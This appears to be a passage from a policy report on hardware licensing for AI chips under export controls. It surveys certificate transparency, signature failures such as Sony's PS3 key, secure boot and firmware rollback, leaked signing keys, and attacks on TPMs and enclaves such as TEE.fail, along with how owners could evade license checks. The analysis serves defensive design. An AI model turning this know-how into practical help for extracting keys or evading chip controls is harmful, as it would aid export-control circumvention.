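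Someone who lies to get a chip license has to avoid being caught at every renewal, but this protects less if renewal is automatic, as it would have to be for millions of chips. Officials would examine an application closely once, and again only if they received new information.

Random inspections are one source of such information, and a small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a data center has licenses for 10,000 chips and 1,000 of them have gone elsewhere, an inspector who asks to see 100 chips, picked at random from the issuer's records, has a 99.997 percent chance of asking for at least one that is missing. If only 100 chips have gone, the chance falls to about 63 percent. The chips should also prove their identity through attestation, since a label on a server is easy to copy.

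Inspections are much less effective at catching lies about who is using the chips. A company can keep every chip at the location listed in its application and rent the computing power to a barred customer over the internet. The licenses would still go to the right chips, and an inspector who counted the chips would find nothing wrong.

### A public log of licenses

After the DigiNotar breach, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system for exposing fraudulent web certificates, and published its specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which return signed receipts. Anyone can search the logs, and their operators can add entries but not change or remove them. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that come without receipts, so a certificate issued in secret does not work in Chrome.

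In September 2015, Google checked the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Staff at Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had created it during testing. Symantec dismissed employees and reported 23 unauthorized test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec recounted and found 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In 2017, more improperly issued certificates were found in the logs, which led to a wider investigation, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

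Logs help only if someone checks them. Starting in February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates appeared in public logs, and Cloudflare had software to watch for such certificates, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

The nearest working example for chip licenses is a private database at Google. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google gives many of its login credentials a unique number and records each one in the database, so its servers can reject a credential that Google never issued. Microsoft's servers had no such check and accepted the forged tokens. A chip without a network connection can't consult a database, but it could refuse any license that lacks a signed receipt from a log. A thief with only the issuer's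 key would then have to submit forged licenses to the log, where the issuer could find them. The log's key would need protection too, since a thief with both keys could sign fake receipts without publishing anything.

A log would help most against insiders, because an auditor could compare it with the approved applications. It would help less against false applications. Google had good reason to look for certificates in its own name, but a front company that applies for licenses for its own chips impersonates no one. Detecting the fraud would require outside knowledge, such as a chipmaker's sales records showing that a particular chip went to a different buyer. A company whose chips had been stolen could also check the log for licenses issued for them.

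Owners would probably object to a fully public log, since it would show competitors how many chips they run and how steadily. A log that only the issuer's auditors, or inspectors from each party to a treaty, could read would avoid this. But fewer people would see it, and at Symantec outsiders kept finding what the company's own checks had missed. A compromise would be to publish a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of each entry. Outsiders could then check that nobody had deleted or changed a record, but they could not read it.

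### When the signature method fails

Hackers got the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software without breaking into Sony. According to the BBC's *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*, a group called fail0verflow spent months studying the console and announced in December 2010 that it could calculate the private key. This was possible because Sony's signing software had used the same random number for every signature, when each one needed a new number. The hacker George Hotz used a similar technique to get the console's master key and published it.

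Sony sued, and its *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011) announced in April that Hotz had accepted a permanent injunction. The injunction bound Hotz, but the number was already public. A member of fail0verflow said the only fix was to issue new hardware.

The PlayStation 3 used the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which the main version of Petrie's 2025 design also uses. Elliptic curves allow short keys and small circuits, and Petrie cites an ECDSA circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. An issuer can avoid Sony's mistake by using well-tested software and a now-standard version of ECDSA that calculates the number for each signature from the message and the private key.

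A weakness in the mathematics of the signature method would let a forger work out the issuer's private key from the public key, which every chip carries. The issuer's vaults and threshold signers would not prevent this, and nobody could patch the weakness.

That danger became much less theoretical on December 2, 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several cryptographic methods it does not approve, including some that protect websites and sign software (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In its guidance, the NSA did not say whether anyone had broken them.

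Cryptographers have been trying to work out what the NSA knows. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, the most widely used size, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but that RSA, an older method, and the larger P-384 curve might remain usable for a while. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier has since heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people. Soghoian also cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' cryptography research. A chip designer may therefore have to choose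 a cryptographic method without knowing which ones have failed.

The official replacements, called post-quantum methods, are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The one for general-purpose signatures, ML-DSA, relies on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some problems of this kind, which one of its AI models had found. According to Matishak and Martin, the company said that the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's urgency surprised him because these methods are relatively new.

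The NSA has changed its encryption advice before. According to *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), by Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin, the agency urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum methods, which NIST finished standardizing in 2024. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch methods as the real measure of readiness. A website can switch through software updates, but a chip with its verification method fixed in silicon cannot.

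A chip might reach customers in 2030 with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in its wiring. A June 2026 executive order requires the US government's most important systems to use post-quantum signatures by 2031. If someone broke the curve in 2032, they could forge licenses for every chip with that key, and the issuer could neither cancel the key nor install another. The NSA has warned that neglecting quantum-resistant protection when buying equipment could "require costly hardware replacement". Replacement would be the only repair for these chips, but their owners would have no reason to hand them over while they still worked.

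A built-in backup key that lets the issuer approve a new main key would not solve this, because an owner who wanted to run unlicensed would never load the approval. The chip has to require signatures by two unrelated methods from the day it is made, so that a forger must break both. A hash-based signature is an obvious partner for ML-DSA because its security depends only on the strength of a well-studied scrambling function. The NSA already accepts some hash-based signatures for signing firmware. They are bulkier, though, and with the kinds the NSA accepts, the signer must never use the same one-time key twice, which is much like the rule Sony broke.

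Petrie's mix of security blocks would have a similar effect, because some would use quantum-resistant methods. A forger who broke ECDSA could satisfy only the ECDSA blocks, and the others would keep the chip from working.

Some blocks could avoid public-key methods. In one version, each block shares a secret key with the issuer. In another, the block holds 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. These versions don't depend on the mathematics now in doubt, but the issuer has to keep a database of every block's secrets, and anyone who copied it could make licenses for all those blocks. In 2011 hackers stole a similar database, the secret keys behind SecurID, a login device with tens of millions of users. The Cyber Safety Review Board says industry also links Storm-0558 to that theft.

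## Keeping altered and outdated firmware off the chip

A license has no effect on a chip whose firmware doesn't check it. In Petrie's 2024 design, secure boot keeps altered firmware off the chip, and a stored minimum version number, called a ratchet, keeps out genuine firmware released before the license check was added. Attestation then shows the issuer which version a chip is running. Data center hardware often has all three mechanisms already, but each mechanism has weaknesses.

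### Secure boot and its failures

When a chip powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the silicon. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on until all the firmware is running. The boot ROM can't be changed after the chip leaves the factory, which prevents tampering but also means the manufacturer can't fix flaws in it.

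On the H100 and the later Blackwell GPUs, a dedicated security processor starts this chain, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The driver, the program on the host computer that operates the GPU, gives the security processor the location of the next piece of firmware. The security processor checks that piece's 3,072-bit RSA signature, and the piece then verifies and loads the main firmware that manages the GPU.

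Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together more of the sequence by experimenting on H100s. On cards that have a separate security chip beside the GPU, that chip also checks the security processor's firmware. They took the order of the chain from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, because NVIDIA documents little about what these processors do.

The GPU's main management firmware comes with the driver, and the host computer supplies it again at each start. A license check would therefore be easy to deliver in a routine driver release. But the owner picks which signed release the GPU receives, so the chip has to enforce a minimum version for this firmware as well as for the firmware stored on the card.

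Secure boot has failed on NVIDIA hardware before. In April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA processor in Nintendo's Switch game console. The flaw let anyone holding a console run any software on it, without laboratory equipment. Nintendo had already sold more than 14 million consoles, and no update could fix them. Nintendo put a corrected chip in later consoles.

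The signature check can also be faulty. In 2025 AMD, which makes server processors as well as GPUs, disclosed that its processors did not properly verify signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. An attacker with administrator rights could load microcode that AMD had never approved. An intruder would first have to gain those rights, but the owner of an AI chip already has them. AMD fixed the flaw with an update, and its customers can confirm through attestation that a machine has the update.

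### Why old firmware stays dangerous

Secure boot can detect fake firmware, but not flaws in a genuine release. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which documents its computers for vehicles, describes how the company handles this. Each piece of software carries a version number inside its signed portion, and the chip stores a minimum version in fuses. The chip starts the software only if its version number is at least the minimum.

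Publishing a corrected release does not change the minimum version recorded in a chip's fuses. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets owners skip the license check, and the chipmaker fixes it in version 8. A chip with a minimum of 5 will accept version 8, but it will also accept version 7, even if the chipmaker withdrew it long ago. The chip remains vulnerable until something raises its minimum to 8.

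On NVIDIA's vehicle computers, the company that builds the finished product decides whether devices may raise their minimum firmware version after sale. A license scheme could not leave that choice to the chip's owner. Petrie would have chipmakers set the minimum at the factory on new chips, and have owners of older chips raise it when they first install the licensing firmware.

A chip can also raise its minimum firmware version only a limited number of times. NVIDIA's vehicle chips have 32 fuses for raising the minimum version of the main startup software in the field, and 16 for some other components. Each increase uses one fuse. If the chipmaker raised the minimum every three months, 32 fuses would last eight years and 16 would last four. Monthly increases would use up 32 fuses in less than three years.

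An attacker could also use the ratchet to disable a chip, by raising the minimum firmware version above every existing release. NVIDIA's vehicle computers can lock their fuses before the operating system starts, to prevent what the documentation calls "malicious over-ratcheting". A licensing scheme for AI chips would need the same precaution, because it has to withstand attempts to disable other people's chips.

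### Bad releases that were already out

NVIDIA once defeated a restriction on its own chips by releasing the wrong software. In February 2021 it announced that a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would mine cryptocurrency at half speed, to leave more cards for gamers (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The company said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent users from removing the limit (PC Gamer, *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*).

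In March, NVIDIA gave developers a test driver that still contained internal code, which switched off the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limit in some configurations. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported the mistake. The driver was a genuine NVIDIA release, so the cards accepted it and miners only had to download it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter* predicted that miners would keep their copies.

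NVIDIA's repair did not cover cards people already owned. Cards shipped from mid-May required a newer driver and would not work with the faulty one, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. The mining limit lasted until May 2022, when NiceHash, a marketplace for mining, released software that restored full speed. An AI chip is worth far more than a gaming card, so its owner would have more reason to keep a copy of a faulty release.

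Even a determined vendor can be slow to withdraw bad software, as Microsoft was with Windows. In January 2022 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows boot manager, the program that starts the operating system, but PCs continued to accept older copies because they still carried a valid Microsoft signature. By October 2022 a seller on criminal forums was offering BlackLotus, malware that exploited this, for $5,000. The security firm ESET confirmed in March 2023 that the malware worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers.

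In May 2023 Microsoft fixed a related flaw and published a way to block the vulnerable boot managers, but left the block switched off. Turning it on would also stop a PC from starting from older recovery disks, installation media and backups. Microsoft said it would not make the block compulsory before January 2026, four years after the original fix.

The list of banned software that each PC stores was too small to hold every vulnerable boot manager. Microsoft therefore planned to withdraw trust from the 2011 certificate used to sign them, and it added a minimum version number, which is a ratchet. The change also depended on every computer maker. Firmware from July 2026 gave NVIDIA's own AI servers the new key that authorizes updates to such lists, according to NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*. Microsoft had created that key in 2023, and the one it replaced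 had expired in June 2026.

Most Windows users would like Microsoft to block malware. An owner who wants to evade a license would welcome every one of these delays.

### Stolen firmware-signing keys

The chipmaker signs firmware with a private key, separate from the issuer's key for licenses. Petrie warns that someone who stole the firmware key could make altered firmware look legitimate, and that a bribed employee could do the same by slipping a weakness into a real release. Neither secure boot nor the ratchet would help, since a thief could sign any firmware with any version number.

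Signing keys have leaked from large hardware companies. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later published two of its code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and attackers soon used them to sign malware. The group also demanded that NVIDIA remove the cryptocurrency mining limit from its cards.

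In 2023, a ransomware gang stole data from the computer maker MSI and published it. In the data, the security firm Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks a computer's startup firmware against the computer maker's key, using a fingerprint of that key stored in fuses. MSI could not change the fuses in computers it had already sold, so those computers will keep accepting firmware signed with the leaked key.

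In 2024 Binarly also found that several manufacturers had shipped hundreds of device models with a test key labeled "do not trust". The private half of that key had leaked too.

A chip can guard against a stolen signing key by storing several public keys and burning a fuse to stop trusting one of them. The H100 brief that Petrie relied on lists key revocation among the card's features. But revocation has the same weakness as the ratchet, because a chip keeps trusting the stolen key until its owner installs an update that revokes it. A chip that required a second signature on firmware, from the issuer or an outside auditor, would not depend on the chipmaker's key alone, but the extra step would slow urgent fixes.

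### What is known about NVIDIA's data center GPUs

The H100 brief mentions rollback protection, but other cards may not have all the same security features. During a chip shortage, NVIDIA offered versions of the A100 80GB and five other cards of that generation without the separate security chip, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. These versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. Only the part number distinguished them, so an issuer would have to know exactly which cards a data center bought.

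NVIDIA's instructions to server owners also leave the strength of its rollback protection unclear. A 2025 NVIDIA guide for DGX B200 servers has a chapter on forcing a return to older firmware, but this is an ordinary maintenance feature and does not prove that an owner could go below the minimum version stored in a GPU's fuses. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that after customers using its confidential computing features install version 1.8.0 of one H100 firmware package, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean that the hardware prevents the downgrade, which would help protect a license scheme, or merely that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong.

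Some GPUs also do not get firmware updates automatically. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, owners wrote that their cards' firmware was too old to support confidential computing. One got the newer version by asking the vendor. Owners of smuggled chips may have no vendor to ask, and they would not want to update if old firmware let them run without a license.

### Proving which version a chip is running

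An issuer would use attestation to check whether an owner had updated the firmware. Each H100 has a unique secret in its fuses. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its attestation reports. A report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The verifier compares these hashes with the correct values, which NVIDIA publishes.

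Reporting the current firmware version is not enough for licensing. A chip may be running the new firmware when it reports while its ratchet still permits the old one, and the owner can then switch back. Petrie therefore wanted the report to include the ratchet's value. AMD's equivalent reports do have such a field. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists four version entries in each report, including the version now running and the minimum version the machine will accept. The paper also notes that attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is free of flaws.

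AMD developed another defense after attackers exploited an earlier design. Its EPYC server processors can protect a cloud customer's virtual machine from the cloud company, and the processor signs a report proving that the protection is on. In the first versions, the processor signed every report with the same permanent key. An attacker could install old firmware, use a flaw in it to extract the key, and then sign reports listing any firmware version.

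Starting with the Milan generation of EPYC processors, AMD used a hash chain to tie the key to the firmware version, as Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. Each processor has a root secret, which its boot ROM hashes repeatedly before giving the result to the firmware. The firmware's version number, from 0 to 255, determines how many times the boot ROM hashes the secret.

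Newer firmware gets a secret that has been hashed fewer times. Version 10 gets it after 245 rounds of hashing and version 11 after 244, not counting a final step that separates the layers of firmware. Version 11 can hash its value once more to obtain version 10's, but version 10 would have to reverse a hash to obtain version 11's. Someone who breaks into version 10 can therefore make reports for version 10 and below, but not for version 11. AMD deliberately lets newer firmware derive the older keys so that a machine can still make reports with the older key while customers switch to the new one.

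This protects a cloud customer well, because the customer holds back its data until it sees a report from a recent version. It protects a license issuer less, because old firmware with no license check can run without anything from the issuer, so rejecting its reports won't stop the chip. Versioned keys would show the issuer who had failed to update, but only the ratchet could keep the old firmware from running.

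### The 2026 attack on AMD's keys

The hash chain is secure only if nobody learns the root secret, since anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version. In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that they could extract it from Milan processors using only software, without opening the machine. They needed full control of the server's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. The attack relied on a boot ROM flaw that AMD had listed in a 2021 bulletin and on incomplete protection of the processor's fuses. With the root secret, they could forge valid reports for any firmware version.

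In its notice *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD called the first stage of the attack a "legacy attack" that it had mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on later firmware. On the theft of the root secret, AMD told Shen and Qin that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attacker must complete the first stage beforehand.

As AMD says, current firmware blocks the first stage of the attack, but whoever controls the machine can put the old firmware back because the boot ROM has no rollback protection of its own. The versioned keys were supposed to make this harmless by exposing the old version, but a forged report hides it. A customer who sees a report from an up-to-date Milan processor cannot be sure that the processor was never attacked.

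A license owner would have all the access the attack requires. Each processor has its own root secret, so an attacker would have to repeat the work on every machine, but rerunning software is much cheaper than repeating laboratory work. The cost per chip would therefore be closer to that of a class break than a physical attack.

Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the fuses that hold the secret and carefully auditing the boot ROM, but both measures would help only future chips. Their finding covers one generation of AMD processors, launched in 2021, and not AI accelerators. It is still relevant to accelerators because the flaw was publicly visible for more than four years before anyone showed how serious it was. Other attacks on the secrets inside chips, including physical attacks, raise problems that firmware updates cannot solve.

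### Forced updates or stable systems

An issuer that cannot install updates itself could still make them compulsory by refusing to renew a chip's license until the chip reported the new version and a raised ratchet. For chips sold before the scheme began, Petrie suggests that the government could require the update by law or make it a condition of favorable treatment for future purchases. The chipmaker could also make the warranty depend on installing the update.

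Installation time is a small part of the burden of updating firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* estimates 63 to 85 minutes for the processor side of an eight-GPU server and 12 minutes for the GPU side. If an owner updated both every three months, the work would take about 0.06 percent of the machine's time, using the lower estimate of 75 minutes in total. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the server must also restart, and some components need their power cut completely. In Petrie's design, the owner would also lose the rest of the current license at each restart.

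Owners have more reason to fear that a new release will break something. NVIDIA warns in its compatibility list that version 1.6.0 of an H100 firmware package might cause GPUs to drop out of the system at startup in one confidential computing mode, and recommends version 1.7.0 instead. An owner who had installed 1.6.0 would want to return to the previous version while waiting for the fix. A ratchet that had already moved up would prevent that, so the scheme itself would keep lawful chips out of use.

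NVIDIA's vehicle computers partly address this by keeping two copies of their startup software and raising the minimum version only as far as the older copy allows, so there is always a working version to fall back on. An AI chip could likewise install an update first and raise its ratchet a few weeks later, after the owner had tested the update. Until then, attackers could still exploit the old flaw.

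A chipmaker could raise the ratchet quickly only for flaws that let owners evade the license, and give ordinary fixes a longer testing period. But each time it announced an urgent increase, it would reveal which older releases were worth attacking. Shen and Qin started from this kind of information by searching AMD's old security bulletins. An owner who wanted to evade the license could read the announcement and keep the old firmware.

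## Keeping secret keys inside the chip

Shen and Qin could forge reports from AMD's processors because they had first extracted a secret from them. An AI chip with a license check would also contain secrets, and its owner would have years to look for them. The owner's gain would depend on which secret they extracted, and designers have a lot of choice about which secrets a chip holds.

### An inventory of the chip's keys

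Some of the keys that a license check relies on are not secret. The issuer's public key can be used to check a license but not to make one, so an owner gains nothing useful by reading it out of the chip. The chip only has to prevent the owner from replacing that key. Copying other keys would do more damage.

| Key in the chip | What someone with a copy could do | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's public key | Check licenses | None |
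| Chipmaker's public key | Check firmware signatures | None |
| Chip's own private key | Sign false reports in that chip's name | One |
| Key that decrypts the firmware | Read the firmware and search it for flaws | Usually every chip of the model |
| License key that the issuer shares with one security block | Make licenses for that block | Part of one |
| License key that the issuer shares with every chip | Make licenses for any chip | All |

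The H100's identity key is a private key stored in the chip's fuses. NVIDIA destroys every other copy during manufacture, according to its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites NVIDIA patents in which only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the key.

Someone who extracted this key could impersonate that GPU, but could not make a license for it. Under Petrie's 2024 proposal, they could falsely report that the GPU had raised its minimum firmware version and used up its licenses. They could also answer an inspector's electronic challenge for a GPU that had left the country. The damage is limited to one chip only if the issuer demands a report from each chip by number. If a service accepts any genuine chip, any number of machines could use one stolen key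 to fool it.

A firmware key is harder to confine to one chip. NVIDIA began encrypting GPU firmware with its T4 card, to make flaws harder to find. If the same file goes to every card of a model, every card has to be able to decrypt it, so one leaked key exposes the code for all of them. In 2017, a hacker published the key to the firmware of the iPhone 5s's Secure Enclave. Outsiders could then study the code, but the key did not unlock anyone's phone. Rohlf would not rely on this kind of secrecy, since he thinks no amount of disguise can guarantee the firmware's security.

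### Checking a license without holding a secret

The main version of Petrie's 2025 design needs none of the secrets in the table. Each security block holds only the issuer's public key, and the nonces it generates are not secret, since the owner carries them to the issuer. Even an owner who photographed every transistor and recorded every signal could not make a license. To get around the licensing, the owner would have to alter the chip, find a flaw in the design, or obtain the issuer's key.

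The design depends on nonces that don't repeat, because a repeated one would make an old license valid again. With 128-bit nonces and 36 trillion earlier licenses, Petrie estimates the chance of a repeat at about 1 in 10^25, provided the generator is truly random. Since true randomness is hard to verify, Petrie suggests that some blocks use a stored counter instead.

Petrie's symmetric-key variant avoids public-key mathematics but gives up this advantage. Each block shares a 256-bit key with the issuer, and that key both makes and checks licenses, so the chip contains everything needed to forge one. The factory also has to write the keys into the chips and send copies to the issuer, which gives attackers two more places to steal them.

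Petrie proposes giving each block a different key, so that extracting one key unlocks only that block. If each key took an hour to extract, a chip with 1,000 blocks would occupy one workstation for almost six weeks. The protection would be much weaker if a program could read all the keys at once.

In the variant with 10,000 secret bits per block, each license reveals 50 of the bits, so after about 100 monthly licenses the owner has seen up to half of them. Petrie estimates that forging a license for that block would then take about a year of guessing. That may be enough for a chip with a five-year working life, but the protection would keep weakening if the chip stayed in use.

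### How copy protection lost its keys

Film studios faced a similar problem, because they had to put decryption keys into devices whose owners might want to copy the films. The DVD system gave each maker of players its own key, and any of the roughly 400 player keys could unlock the decryption key stored on each disc. In 1999 programmers used an ordinary PC to extract the key from a software player made by Xing, which had protected it poorly. That October they published a program that decrypted films.

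The studios could leave a leaked player key off future discs, but within weeks another programmer, Frank Stevenson, showed that the cipher was weak enough for people to calculate other keys. DVDs kept the same system, and the industry went to court. Studios won a US injunction against a magazine that had published the program, but Norwegian courts acquitted one of its creators, Jon Lech Johansen.

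AACS, the system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, used stronger cryptography and made keys easier to withdraw. Early in 2007 hackers used a PC and a software player to find a key that worked on every disc released up to then. In April the body that ran AACS withdrew the affected players' keys, which forced their users to update. It also changed the key for new discs from late May, but the replacement was public within about a day of those discs going on sale. The older discs stayed unprotected because discs could not be changed once sold.

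The worst loss of secret keys was in HDCP, an Intel system that encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Each device had its own secret keys, but the licensing body calculated all of them from a single master key so that any two devices could recognize each other. In 2001 Scott Crosby and colleagues warned that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to work out the master key. In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, and Intel confirmed it was genuine.

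HDCP could ban individual devices through lists that came with new films. These lists could stop people from using one device's stolen keys, but they could not stop someone who had the master key, who could create as many valid device keys as they liked, including ones identical to those of televisions in people's homes. Changing the master key would have required new keys in every player and screen already sold, but manufacturers had built the old keys into the hardware. Intel threatened to sue anyone who used the master key to make unlicensed devices. In 2011 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used the master key to read protected video with equipment costing about €200. Later versions of HDCP used different cryptography, which required new hardware at both ends of the cable.

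An issuer using Petrie's symmetric variant could repeat this mistake by calculating every block's key from one master key to avoid keeping a database. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each need a billion keys, which at 32 bytes each take up only 32 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The issuer can therefore generate every key at random and store them all, so that no set of extracted keys reveals another.

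### Keys taken from trusted platform modules

A trusted platform module, or TPM, does much the same job as the H100's identity key, because it signs reports with a private key that should never leave it. In November 2019 Daniel Moghimi and colleagues disclosed TPM-FAIL, a flaw in Intel's firmware-based TPM and in a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics. The time each module took to sign revealed a little about the random number in that signature, the same kind of number that Sony had failed to change on the PlayStation 3. The researchers used these timings to work out the private key.

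In the TPM-FAIL attack, researchers recovered a secret key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes on a computer they controlled. In another test, they recovered a server's key over a fast network in about five hours. They needed no special equipment. The attack also affected an STMicroelectronics chip that had passed an independent security certification. Intel released a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version that the researchers tested and found secure against the attack. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that TPM-FAIL undermined the core purpose of a TPM without requiring physical access.

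In a 2023 attack called faulTPM, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets of the TPM built into AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The attack required about $200 of equipment and two to three hours of physical access to each machine. The researchers could then decrypt disks on computers that relied on the TPM alone. AMD replied that its processor security typically doesn't cover physical attacks, and pointed to protections in future products.

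Nobody has shown that faulTPM works on an AI accelerator, but its figures suggest how long an attack might take on each chip. At three hours each, 10,000 chips would take 30,000 hours, or about two months for 20 workstations running nonstop. The earlier example, at a day per chip, took 500 days. A designer who is counting on delay needs to know which of these figures is closer, and the answer may change over the chip's life.

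### Keys taken from secure enclaves

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that secure enclaves are meant to separate who runs a chip from who secures it. In August 2018, two academic teams disclosed Foreshadow, a serious attack on Intel's enclave system, Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The attack used a flaw in how Intel processors work ahead on instructions, required only software, and let the researchers extract the key a machine used to prove that its enclaves were genuine.

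To protect privacy, Intel had designed SGX so that its reports did not identify the machine that signed them. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore make fake enclaves anywhere look genuine, and a customer could not tell which machine the key came from. Intel distributed updates, renewed the keys and corrected the flaw in later processors. A license issuer would have no reason to offer this anonymity, since it needs to know which chip sent each report.

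Researchers published three cheap physical attacks on enclaves in the autumn of 2025. In September, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham revealed Battering RAM, which uses a small circuit board, costing less than €50, placed between a server's processor and its memory. According to KU Leuven, the attack gave the team access to data inside Intel and AMD enclaves, required only limited access to the motherboard and left no trace. The Hacker News (2025) reported that on AMD systems it also bypassed the firmware fixes for an attack the same team had published the year before.

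WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published at about the same time, used a similar device on Intel servers with the same older type of memory, DDR4. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the group extended it into TEE.fail in October. In their own *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers with newer DDR5 memory. The attack required both physical access and control of the operating system. They monitored memory traffic using under $1,000 of parts from secondhand marketplaces, whereas earlier research had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. From a fully updated Intel server, they extracted the key used to certify its enclaves, and could then sign reports for code running with no protection.

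Secret Network, a blockchain service that uses enclaves to keep transactions private, made a similar mistake to HDCP's. All the computers that processed its transactions held the same master key in their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking a test machine of their own, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. After learning of WireTap, the service stopped accepting new computers and allowed only those on a list it trusted, as Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

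### What TEE.fail showed about NVIDIA

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check without extracting a key from any GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a CPU enclave to protect the program that uses the GPU, so a remote customer needs reports from both the CPU and the GPU. The researchers forged the CPU's report with the key they had extracted. For the GPU, they presented a genuine report from a different computer. Goodin explains that this worked because nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. A customer would believe that a private conversation with an AI model was protected when it was not, and the attacker would not have to own a GPU.

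Customers of NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs check a report from the CPU as well as one from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A license issuer that relied on both reports would be exposed to the weaknesses of whatever CPU the owner had chosen.

Borrowed reports would be less of a problem for a license issuer than for these customers. The customers wanted proof that some genuine GPU was protecting their work, whereas the issuer would ask for a report from a particular chip, and no other chip has the key to sign it. But the issuer still could not tell where that chip was. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that enclave reports describe the running code and its processor, but not who has the machine.

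### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

AMD announced no fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel also left its earlier position unchanged. Both companies had already excluded such attacks from what their enclaves protect against.

Chipmakers have a commercial reason for this. Most customers for these products rent computers from a cloud company that locks its buildings and vets its staff. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential computing services as essentially joint products of chipmakers and cloud operators. The chipmaker protects the data from the operator's software, and the operator keeps intruders away from the hardware.

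Stronger protection is also expensive. The memory encryption in today's server enclaves always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which is the weakness behind the 2025 attacks. The first version of SGX avoided this weakness but protected at most a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers may need to protect terabytes, and Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would bring "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership". Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix.

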